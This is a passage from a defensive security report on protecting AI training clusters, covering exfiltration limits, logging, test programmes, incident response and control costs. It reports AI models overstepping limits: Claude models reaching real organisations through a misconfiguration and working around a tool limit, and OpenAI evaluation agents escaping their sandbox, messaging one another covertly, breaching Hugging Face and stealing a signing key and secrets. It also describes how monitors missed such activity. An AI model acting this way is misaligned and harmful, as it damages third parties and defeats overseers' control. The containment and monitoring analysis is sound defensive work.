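| 100% (the second rule adds nothing) | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The operator should therefore count how often both rules fire on ordinary days rather than multiply their error rates. It helps to pair rules whose false alarms have different causes. A storage fault does not make data arrive at a node outside the job, so the flow records were the most useful evidence in the token example.

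Requiring two signals before alerting misses more thefts. If each of two rules catches 70 percent of thefts and their misses are independent, both fire on only 49 percent. Alerting when either fires would catch 91 percent, but with about twice as many false alarms as one rule. A sensible compromise is to send single signals to a low-priority list and call an analyst only when several concern the same job or account.

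### Detection time and theft time

Staff also need enough time to act on an alert. Suppose the log entry takes a minute to arrive, the rule takes another minute to run, the alert waits 30 minutes for an analyst, and the analyst spends 20 minutes checking it and 8 minutes cutting the connection. The whole response then takes one hour. Under the 10 Mb/s limit discussed earlier, a thief needs 28 hours to send out a trillion-parameter model compressed 16-fold, so the team has plenty of time. At 1 Gb/s, the theft takes 17 minutes and finishes before the team can stop it. False alerts lengthen the delay because real ones wait behind them.

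An operator can use the same comparison to choose the outbound limit. If the slowest realistic response takes three days, such as over a holiday weekend, the limit should be no higher than the model's compressed size divided by three days. For a model compressed to 125 gigabytes, that is about 3.9 Mb/s. An operator who wants to allow for 100-fold compression needs a limit of about 0.6 Mb/s. Both figures assume that an alert comes soon after the theft starts.

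When a key is stolen, staff have to act before its first harmful use, and they may have less than two minutes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly when most are false, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when the possible theft is a slow copy of the weights, but much riskier when an administrator credential may have been stolen. The alert rule for stolen administrator credentials therefore needs a false-alarm rate low enough to allow an automatic response.

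### How much to log

Axelsson estimated that a few dozen workstations could produce about a million audit records a day. A GPU node with a modern host sensor might produce 50 records a second. At 500 bytes per record, 2,000 such nodes would write 4.3 terabytes a day, or about 1.6 petabytes a year. If the logs compress tenfold, a year of them takes about as much space as 11 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. A company training such models can afford the storage, but searching that much data quickly is expensive.

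Many switches reduce the volume of flow records by sampling, for example by examining one packet in 1,000. This works well for large transfers. A 2-terabyte copy takes about 1.4 billion packets, so the sample contains 1.4 million of them and gives the size of the transfer to within about 0.2 percent. Sending out a stolen key might take only ten packets, including those that open and close the connection, and the sample has a 1 percent chance of containing any of them. An intruder who scans 200 machines with one packet each has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

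Operators should therefore record every connection that crosses a zone boundary and sample only the traffic within zones. Default deny keeps the number of boundary connections manageable. A reasonable starting point for retention is:

| Record | What to keep | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials issued, permission changes, administrators' commands | Everything | At least a year |
| Connections across zone boundaries, including blocked attempts | Every connection | A year |
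| Data sent through each exit from the cluster | Daily totals | As long as the weights are worth stealing |
| Storage and host logs | Everything for 30 to 90 days, then daily totals for each identity | A year |
| Traffic within a zone | Samples and switch counters | 30 days |

Keeping logs for a year is useful because some incidents are discovered months after they happen. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes one that happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. Logs kept for only 90 days would have been deleted by then.

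### Anthropic's untested assumption

That report covers the January incident and the three mentioned earlier. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems through an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills in environments built by an outside company, Irregular, and the instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until late July.

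Trying once to reach an outside address before each run would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic agrees that checking every internet access path beforehand would have helped, as would real-time monitoring. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so staff might well have had time to stop them if the first outside connection had raised an alert. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

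At the time, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. In July, the company searched 141,006 runs and found six that belonged to three incidents. A random 1 percent sample of those runs would have had a 6 percent chance of including any of the six.

The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set that contained the January incident. Staff noticed the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents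 and nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's records contain no others, though the scan would have missed an incident that left no such signs in a transcript.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught them. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A flow record would have shown the outside connection regardless of what the model wrote, so operators who use AI to review alerts should give it network records as well as the agent's own account.

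Not every case involved misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes later, much less severe cases, including some in which Claude worked around limits on a web-fetching tool. Tests therefore need to include software that tries to get past a limit, because testing only with software that respects the limit cannot show whether the limit works.

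### A test programme

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* lists the control in the High baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to test, and Thiergart and colleagues apply the control to weight enclaves without setting a frequency either. An operator could therefore meet the requirement with very infrequent tests. The frequencies below are more useful for a cluster with valuable weights.

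| Test | Frequency | What a pass shows | What it does not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt connections that the flow table forbids | Daily | The boundary blocked those connections from those machines | Whether data can leave through permitted services |
| Try to send harmless data out | Every three months | The testers could not beat the controls on the routes they tried | Whether another route exists |
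| Use a planted credential | Monthly | The log, the rule and the alert worked on that occasion | How often the rule raises false alarms, or whether a thief who acted differently would trigger it |
| Repeat the connection checks | After each configuration change | The change did not open any of the connections tested | Whether it opened a connection outside the test list |

The example cluster of 200 servers has 13,704 ordered pairs of machines that the flow table does not allow to connect. Trying 20 services on each pair takes 274,080 attempts, or about 46 minutes at 100 a second. The same test on 5,000 machines in ten closed zones would take 52 days, so operators of a larger cluster have to test a random sample. If 1 percent of machines have a faulty rule, testing ten machines has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one, while testing 300 has a 95 percent chance.

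A forbidden connection also fails if the target is switched off, which can make a broken boundary look sound. Each target needs a program that answers test connections, and the operator should confirm that a permitted machine can reach it. The tests should also trigger the rule for internal scanning. Analysts can match those alerts to the test schedule, but they shouldn't exempt the testing machine from the rule, because an intruder who took it over could then scan the cluster unnoticed.

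For an exfiltration test, staff send a file of random numbers to a company-owned server outside the cluster. They should not use real weights, because a failed control would leak them. The test should cover every permitted exit and every indirect route on the operator's graph. To test a combined 10 Mb/s limit, all 120 GPU nodes can send data through the permitted exits at once for ten minutes. No more than 750 megabytes should arrive. If 90 gigabytes arrive, the limit is being applied to each node separately instead of to their combined traffic.

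AI models can help with these tests. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. When Anthropic scanned transcripts from its own recent evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

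To stage a credential theft, a tester takes a credential from a harmless test job and uses it from another zone. Only one manager should know in advance, and some tests should run at night. The tester records when the credential was used, when the alert appeared and when a person responded. Even if all 30 of 30 staged thefts raise an alert, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. The result is also weak evidence about real thefts if the people who wrote the alert rules designed the staged ones.

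An automatic check after each network change can find a mistake in minutes, while a weekly check leaves it open for three and a half days on average. The operator still needs the daily checks because some failures don't follow a recorded network change. For example, an automated visit from outside without a login would have exposed the disabled login check at METR.

### Measures a reviewer can ask for

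An auditor, insurer or board member usually can't run these tests, but can ask the operator for a few numbers:

- The share of zone boundaries with tested rules. Nine zones make 72 ordered pairs, plus nine routes from a zone to the internet. If last week's checks covered 63 of these 81 boundaries, coverage is 78 percent, and the reviewer should ask which 18 are missing.
- The share of credentials with a named owner. The total has to come from issuers' logs and secret scans, because a company's official register leaves out forgotten keys. If scans and logs reveal 1,200 long-lived keys and 1,080 have owners, analysts will have nobody to ask when one of the other 120 raises an alert.
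- The time from a staged theft to an alert, including the median, the slowest case and the number of misses. If two of 20 thefts never raised an alert, a median based on the other 18 hides the most important result.
- The number of alerts per analyst per day, and the share that turned out to be real.

A company can improve all these figures without improving its security, for example by staging only easy thefts or by closing alerts without checking them. The reviewer should therefore choose the machine and the hour for at least one staged theft, watch it happen, and compare the result with the company's own figures.

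## Responding to an alert, with the OpenAI breach of July 2026 as the case

When an alert arrives, staff may have to stop an intruder without erasing the evidence or losing a training run that has cost millions of dollars. They may have to do this at night with few people available, so the operator should decide in advance what order to take the steps in and who is authorized to take each one.

| Step | Who decides | What delay costs |
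| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the alert | On-call analyst | Every later step waits |
| Cut the zone's egress | On-call analyst, alone | 4.5 GB of weights an hour, or any number of keys |
| Revoke the credential and everything issued from it | On-call analyst for one job, two senior staff for a signing key | The intruder can issue new credentials |
| Preserve evidence | Incident lead, with legal advice | Restarts erase memory, and old logs expire |
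| Save or stop the run | Incident lead, after hearing from the run's owner | A compromised job keeps working for the intruder |
| Rebuild | Head of infrastructure, with the security team's approval to reconnect | $32,000 an hour while the run waits |
| Rotate the remaining credentials | Each credential's owner, with the incident lead checking | Any key left unchanged is a way back in |

These figures assume a 10 Mb/s outbound limit and a run on 2,000 eight-GPU nodes at $2 per GPU-hour.

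### Confirming the alert and closing the exits

At this stage the analyst needs to know whether the activity has an innocent explanation, and can work out later how the intruder got in. In the earlier example of the stolen storage token, the analyst only needs to check whether the scheduler moved job 4172 to node 37. If nobody can explain the activity within about ten minutes, the analyst should treat it as a theft. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its breach. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

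Activity that triggers an alert may be harmful even if it comes from a known job, because thieves and misbehaving AI agents also work through jobs. The response team should avoid the company's usual chat system, which the intruder may be reading. During the July breach, AI agents used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's Slack messages (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

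The analyst should cut the zone's egress next, because the cut is easy to reverse and most training jobs can continue without egress. The block has to be at the zone boundary, since an intruder with root can remove a block on the node itself, and it has to cover indirect routes. The analyst should also cut the suspect machine off from other zones but leave it switched on.

The order changes if the stolen credential works from outside the network, as METR's did. Cutting egress would not hinder the thief, so the analyst should revoke the credential first.

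### Why revoking one token may not be enough

Intruders often use one credential to obtain others. Suppose a thief uses a stolen administrator login to create two accounts. With each account, the thief issues three API keys and submits five jobs, and each job receives one certificate on each of ten nodes. If staff revoke only the stolen login, the thief still has two accounts, six keys and 100 certificates.

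Staff can use the issuers' logs to trace everything the stolen credential created or requested since the earliest time the thief could have had it, then check each of those items the same way. They should disable the accounts they find before revoking keys and stopping jobs, because the thief can use a working account to create new ones.

Revocation can also take effect slowly. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked one-hour token may work until it expires. Blocking it sooner requires each service to keep a list of identities to reject and to close any connections those identities have open.

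A stolen signing key is worse because the thief can make tokens that the issuer never recorded. These tokens pass the signature check, and searching the logs won't produce a complete list of them. The operator has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one immediately, which also invalidates every legitimate credential signed with it. A routine replacement accepts both keys for a time, and that overlap would let the thief in.

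A SPIRE server that signs 500 certificates a second could replace those of 2,000 nodes in four seconds. If the nodes also have to prove their identity again, the replacement could take half an hour or more under the default limits described earlier. The operator should rehearse this, because any service not set up to trust the new key will stop working.

### Preserving evidence

A compromised node's memory may hold the intruder's programs and the keys the intruder used. Restarting the node erases that memory, so staff should copy it first. Copying 2 terabytes over a 25 Gb/s link takes about 11 minutes. Staff should also suspend the automatic deletion of logs. The memory copies and saved files will contain working credentials, so they belong in restricted storage that no job can read.

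Legal advisers should take part because courts and regulators may want the same evidence. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

### Pausing a large run without losing it

If staff simply kill a run, they lose all the work since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every three hours, that is 90 minutes on average, or $48,000 on 16,000 GPUs. An orderly pause loses a few minutes:

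1. The scheduler warns the training program that it has to stop.
2. The program finishes the current step, so that every node has weights from the same point in training.
3. Each node writes its share of the checkpoint to its own disk, including the extra running figures, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. For a trillion-parameter model on 2,000 nodes, each share is about 7 gigabytes and takes a few seconds to write.
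4. The nodes copy their shares to checkpoint storage, in a directory that the job cannot change afterwards. The storage servers record a fingerprint of each file.
5. The scheduler ends the job and reserves the nodes, so that no other job starts on a machine that may be compromised.

Freezing the program in place looks simpler, but the communication software usually treats a long silence as a failure and ends the job.

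An intruder may have altered the weights or hidden malicious code in a checkpoint file, and a fingerprint taken after the change would not reveal it. It is safest to restart from the last checkpoint saved before the earliest sign of the intrusion. If that checkpoint is three days old, repeating the work costs about $2.3 million, so the incident lead will want good evidence of when the intrusion began. The operator has to keep old checkpoints long enough to allow this.

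If the intruders are the AI agents inside a run, staff should stop the run without waiting to save it. Stopping an evaluation loses only some test results, so the on-call analyst should be able to stop any evaluation without asking the team that runs it.

### Rebuilding and rotating

The operator should reinstall, from clean copies, every machine the intruder could have controlled, because deleting only the files staff have found will probably miss others. Reinstalling 2,000 nodes in groups of 100, at 20 minutes per group, takes nearly seven hours and costs about $213,000 in idle time. Before reconnecting anything, staff need to close the route the intruder used and repeat the connection tests.

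Staff should revoke credentials they know were stolen at once but replace the rest after the rebuild, because an intruder could copy a new key placed on a compromised machine. They have to replace every credential the intruder could have read, even without evidence that anyone used it. Replacing the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI would take one person about 160 hours at ten minutes each, so the process has to be largely automatic. Staff should immediately tell any other companies whose credentials were stolen.

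### The OpenAI breach, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. They ran mostly on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but also on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a detailed timeline, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings.

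The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but many of them used one shared credential for the same internal package service, which did. Because agents could write files to the service, they began leaving messages there for one another. They eventually reached the internet through it, looking for answers to their test.

| Date | Failure | Control that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From May | Many workloads could write to one package service with one credential | Read-only mirrors, one per zone, and a separate identity for each workload |
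| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but nobody stopped them | A rule that every forbidden connection goes to the incident team |
| 27 June | Staff traced a port-sweep alert (a sign that a machine is probing others for open services) to an evaluation and let it continue | On-call authority to cut egress and stop an evaluation |
| 5–7 July | Staff repaired the service and resumed evaluations, with a way out still open | A search for indirect routes and an exfiltration test before reconnecting |
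| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and then breached Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Default-deny egress and an alert on any unlisted connection |
| 13 July | Agents copied the package service's signing key | A key-management service that never releases the key |
| 19 July | The copied key still worked, and agents went on to control a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets | Key replacement, a separate control plane and narrow access to secrets |
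| 19 July | More than five hours passed between an alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation | A time limit on confirmation and a central way to stop jobs |

The second alert, on 5 July, came after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. New workloads no longer contained the shared credential, and the known weaknesses were blocked. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through the service again. The repair had fixed specific flaws, but the service was still connected to the internet and every sandbox could still reach it, which was what had made those flaws dangerous.

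Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual calls to its identity systems. At 14:43, agents read the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the company's own security sensors. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and gives them 30 more to show that an alert is false. That rule would have paused the evaluation by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

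The company did not restrict the sandboxes' outbound access until 20 July. That day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, blocked ExploitGym from running, and cut the sandboxes off from the package service. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. These credentials linked the two companies' incidents, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

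Finding every affected job took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that family of research models, but they found another version in use on 29 July. A central list of running jobs and the models each one uses would have helped staff find the affected jobs.

The signing key also shows that a stolen credential can still be used after the intruder who took it has gone. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found a copy of the key material in readable storage and created a new administrator token. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving this material behind. But OpenAI dates the theft of the key to 13 July, a week after that cleanup. More likely, nobody replaced the key because nobody noticed the theft for six days.

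Green criticizes the repair for a different reason, saying OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known operating-system flaw to take over the machine running the service.

### What OpenAI has done and what it has promised

The technical report lists remedies under the heading "Changes made", but describes many of them as still in progress. The table separates the completed changes from those in progress, and includes later announcements.

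| Measure | Done | Under way or promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower egress | Removed the package service from the sandboxes in July; moved training to environments without internet access by November | In August, was still reducing outbound access across the research clusters |
| Two independent layers of network isolation | In August, described one layer at the sandbox and another at the cluster for high-risk work; added more blocks after a failure in September | Continuous testing by AI agents |
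| Host sensors | Had some monitoring before the breach | In August, was adding more |
| Decoys | None described as complete in August | In August, was adding tripwires based on deception |
| Faster shutdown | Central stop system for frontier research, announced in November | Extension to other research, and immediate stops |
| Response rules | Round-the-clock paging and the 30-minute rule | Severity levels, clearer authority to decide, and automatic stops when nobody answers |

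OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what the agents had done.

These changes slowed the company's research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. A two-week pause that left a 16,000-GPU cluster idle would cost about $10.8 million.

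On 20 September, with the new defences in place, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through the name-lookup service. A name server limited to internal names would have blocked this route. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A review found other attempts by the same route that monitoring had missed. Forkast's articles appear to be written by AI, so the exact times may be unreliable, but Green also reports the route and the resulting pause.

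OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the connection. This suggests that neither of the layers described in August covered name lookups in September. Two layers protect independently only if each one covers every route.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. The company used its strongest models to test the boundaries, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is much better to discover these weaknesses in a deliberate test than in an incident, but the hardened design still had several.

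The stop system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced in November, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. When monitoring or staff mark a job for stopping, the system refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If the system fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. That is the safe choice, but an outage would interrupt all of those research jobs at once.

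Stopping a model's output doesn't end programs the model has already started on other machines or cancel credentials it has copied, so staff still have to cut egress and revoke credentials. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The earlier automatic stop failed in September, so operators of such a system should test the automatic stop as regularly as they test the alerts.

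### A new threat or an ordinary isolation failure

OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation. In its view, defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. Each agent could build on what others had learned, even across evaluations, so removing one did little to remove the knowledge it had shared.

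Horatau considers the breach an ordinary failure of isolation and incident response. OpenAI put a shared service with internet access inside the boundary that was supposed to isolate the agents, and gave many of them the same login. Horatau argues that security engineers have dealt with such problems for over 30 years, and that modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, are designed on the assumption that an intruder will eventually get out. On this view, much of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability came from both the models and a badly designed environment. The message board, for example, required no security flaw.

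The two views are closer than they sound. OpenAI says that groups of agents do not change the rules of intrusion, and that segmentation, limited permissions and strong authentication are still vital. The practical disagreement is over whether ordinary controls, properly applied, would be enough.

Better controls and an earlier response would probably have helped a great deal in the July breach. Separate credentials and read-only mirrors would have removed the original message board, and stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they breached Hugging Face. But later evidence supports OpenAI's warning. OpenAI's own models escaped hardened virtual machines in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's carefully reviewed test network in every run, so fixing the mistakes of July would not be enough to contain models like these.

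Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers argue better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, and that companies also have to change how the models behave. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary tests with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, models attacked infrastructure outside the task less than a hundredth as often. Such measures could make an escape attempt much less likely, but they wouldn't protect against a human thief or an agent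 that a thief controls.

The account of what staff did on 19 July, the day of the alert, and on 20 July comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but their review covers only events from 26 June to 13 July.

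## Choosing controls for a given cluster and attacker

Few operators have to contain models like the ones OpenAI was testing in July, and few can afford every control described so far. Which controls are practical depends on what the cluster holds and who is likely to want it.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale, from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), sorts attackers into five classes by skill, time and budget, and defines a security level for stopping each class. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies.

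| Level | Attacker it should stop | Networks | Access | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Commercial security products | Second factor at login, minimal permissions | A log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | One skilled professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted traffic | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions | Logs of all sensitive actions, tracking of every copy of the weights |
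| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Dedicated machines for weights | Approval by several people, and only through software that hinders copying | Automatic detection of unusual activity, decoys |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output | Confidential computing, special hardware at every outside connection | Logs protected by hardware, regular attempts to steal the weights |
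| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's infrastructure | A completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone who enters | Routine device inspections, a search for unknown flaws |

Each level includes the ones below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because stronger attackers are more likely to get through any one layer. The levels are benchmarks for planning, and nobody certifies companies against them.

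The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above SL2, opinions ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They argued most heatedly about limits on output, which some thought very useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic's experience since 2025 suggests that a company with many customers can at least operate under such limits, but there is no public evidence that the limits have stopped a thief.

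In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five levels for protecting secret methods, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. Network segmentation appears at the third level for methods and air-gapped networks at the fourth, while RAND requires a completely isolated network for weights at the fifth. A company can choose different levels for methods and weights, and many will protect weights more strictly because isolating a file disrupts work less than isolating a team.

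The bigger change since 2024 is in the attackers. RAND's scale is based on the assumption that skill costs money, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's test network well within the budget and time that RAND gives an amateur. This is a good reason for operators to plan for one level higher than they would have chosen in 2024, although it does not prove that an amateur could now complete a whole theft.

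### What each control costs

The table gives estimated first-year costs for the worked example of 200 servers, assuming 100 staff. That cluster's GPUs cost about $16.8 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. The controls are listed in order of protection gained for the cost, adjusted for which controls depend on others.

| Control | Protection gained | Money | Staff time | Effect on training speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
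| Hardware keys for staff logins | High against stolen passwords | $10,000 | 2 weeks | None |
| Isolated management network | High, since it guards every server | $50,000 | 3 weeks | None |
| Canary credentials | Medium, and only if a thief tries one | Almost none | 1 week | None |
| Default-deny egress and internal name lookup | High for weights, medium for keys | $20,000 | 12 weeks | None after the first blocked downloads |
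| Zones on the general network | High against lateral movement | Almost none with existing switches | 16 weeks | Negligible |
| One combined outbound limit | High for large models, none for keys | $20,000 | 4 weeks | None at one site, severe across several |
| Short-lived workload credentials | High against copied keys | $50,000 | 26 weeks | Negligible |
| Joined logs and analysts on duty day and night | High if staff can act in time | $1.2 million | 6 people permanently | None |
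| Rules for each job on the network cards | Medium to high between teams | $240,000 | 26 weeks | No measurable loss of bandwidth when software checks only new connections |
| Confidential computing | High against people with access to the machine | $1.8 million to $4 million in extra GPU time | 12 weeks | 11 to 24% slower on one server, probably far worse across several |
| Air-gapped weight enclave | Highest | Tens of millions or more | Years | None on the GPUs, but researchers work more slowly |

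Only two entries in the last column rest on measurements. Wang and colleagues tested checks on new connections, and Asad and Grunseid tested confidential computing on one eight-GPU server. The estimates of lost GPU time apply the second result to the whole cluster, so they are probably too low. Everything else in the table, including the protection ratings, is a judgement. Operators should replace the prices with real quotations.

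The ranking changes little even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of two. The first seven controls require about $150,000 and 64 weeks of staff time. At $4,000 a week, the total is roughly $400,000, or 2.4 percent of the annual cost of the GPUs. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that these foundations are important, because staff cannot monitor or restrict systems they do not control.

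They also agreed that confidential computing was the best next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. It is now usable on a single server but still hard to justify for a large training job.

### A university cluster

One example is a university with 50 GPU nodes, 300 users and two administrators, who can spend 80 hours on security in the first month. Most of its models start from public weights, which need no protection from copying. The likely thieves are criminals who want computing time or credentials. A thief who quietly used a tenth of the GPUs over a two-week holiday would take about $27,000 worth of computing time. SL2 is a sensible target, with stricter rules for any medical or commercial data.

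In the first month, the administrators should:

1. Require a second factor at the login hosts (20 hours).
2. Remove the servers' control computers from the campus network (24 hours).
3. Close the accounts of people who have left (16 hours).
4. List every machine and its owner (16 hours).
5. Plant canaries in home directories and old notebooks (4 hours).

Over the first year, they can send the GPU nodes' web traffic through a proxy with a list of allowed sites, replace permanent SSH keys with certificates that last a day, and put sensitive data in its own storage zone with whole nodes reserved for it. Nobody is on duty at night, so the scheduler should automatically suspend an account if someone uses its canary. If the alarm were false, one researcher would lose a night's work.

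Workload identity and an assessment against NIST's moderate baseline can wait until the second year or later. Round-the-clock analysts would cost more than the cluster justifies, but several universities could share a team.

### A company renting GPUs

A company that rents 64 nodes to train a 100-billion-parameter model on private data has a harder problem, because another company controls much of the equipment. FAI's survey of standards covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant, so the customer has to settle many of these points in the contract.

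| System | Who usually controls it | What to put in the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator fabric | The provider, though the customer may be able to add some rules | How the provider separates tenants, including on NVLink, and the customer's right to test it |
| Management network | The provider alone | No route from any tenant to the control computers, and clean firmware before each handover |
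| Outbound rules and cloud accounts | The customer | An emergency number that can cut egress within 15 minutes, day or night |
| Logs of jobs, logins and cloud changes | The customer, if it turns them on | Export to storage outside the rented account |
| Logs of switches, control computers and building access | The provider | A year's retention, and copies within a day of a request |
| Disks and storage | Both | Encryption keys held by the customer, and proof of erasure |
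| The provider's staff | The provider | The customer's approval before anyone opens a session on its machines, except in emergencies |

The contract should also require the provider to report a suspected breach within 24 hours, even if it has not confirmed that the customer lost anything. Some GPU providers rent their buildings or machines from other companies, and the same terms have to bind those companies too. A small customer that cannot negotiate all of this should at least insist on whole nodes, outside logs and breach notices, and choose another provider if it cannot get them.

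Limits on outbound bandwidth help this company less than they help a frontier laboratory. An attacker who compressed the weights 16-fold, from 200 gigabytes to 12.5, could copy them out in under three hours at 10 Mb/s. Making the theft take three days would require a limit of about 0.4 Mb/s. The company should rely more on lists of permitted destinations and on policies that name the storage accounts its jobs may write to.

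In the first month, it should sign these terms, turn on every available log, require hardware keys for the cloud accounts and remove permission-editing rights from jobs. By the end of the first year, it should have default-deny egress, a separate identity for each job and a response rehearsed with the provider, including one call to the emergency number at night. Later it can move its most valuable work to dedicated racks, or use confidential computing for jobs that fit on one server. Confidential computing is the only measure in this plan that limits what a dishonest employee of the provider could read from a running machine.

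### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

Large laboratories rent machines too, and in November 2025 a critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy. For models that needed ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it to being highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. But the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had access to systems that process weights or could request that access. Before Anthropic broadened this exclusion in May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

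Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Anthropic's models. The critic argued that an executive at one of them could give an espionage team physical access to the servers, and a competent team could then extract the weights. The critic read the policy as promising protection against this, because employees of another company are not Anthropic's insiders. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

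Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. A second employee said at first that the May change had put this threat out of scope. He later explained that he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights. He thought the policy covered a provider's staff who could touch the machines but lacked that authorisation, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know every detail.

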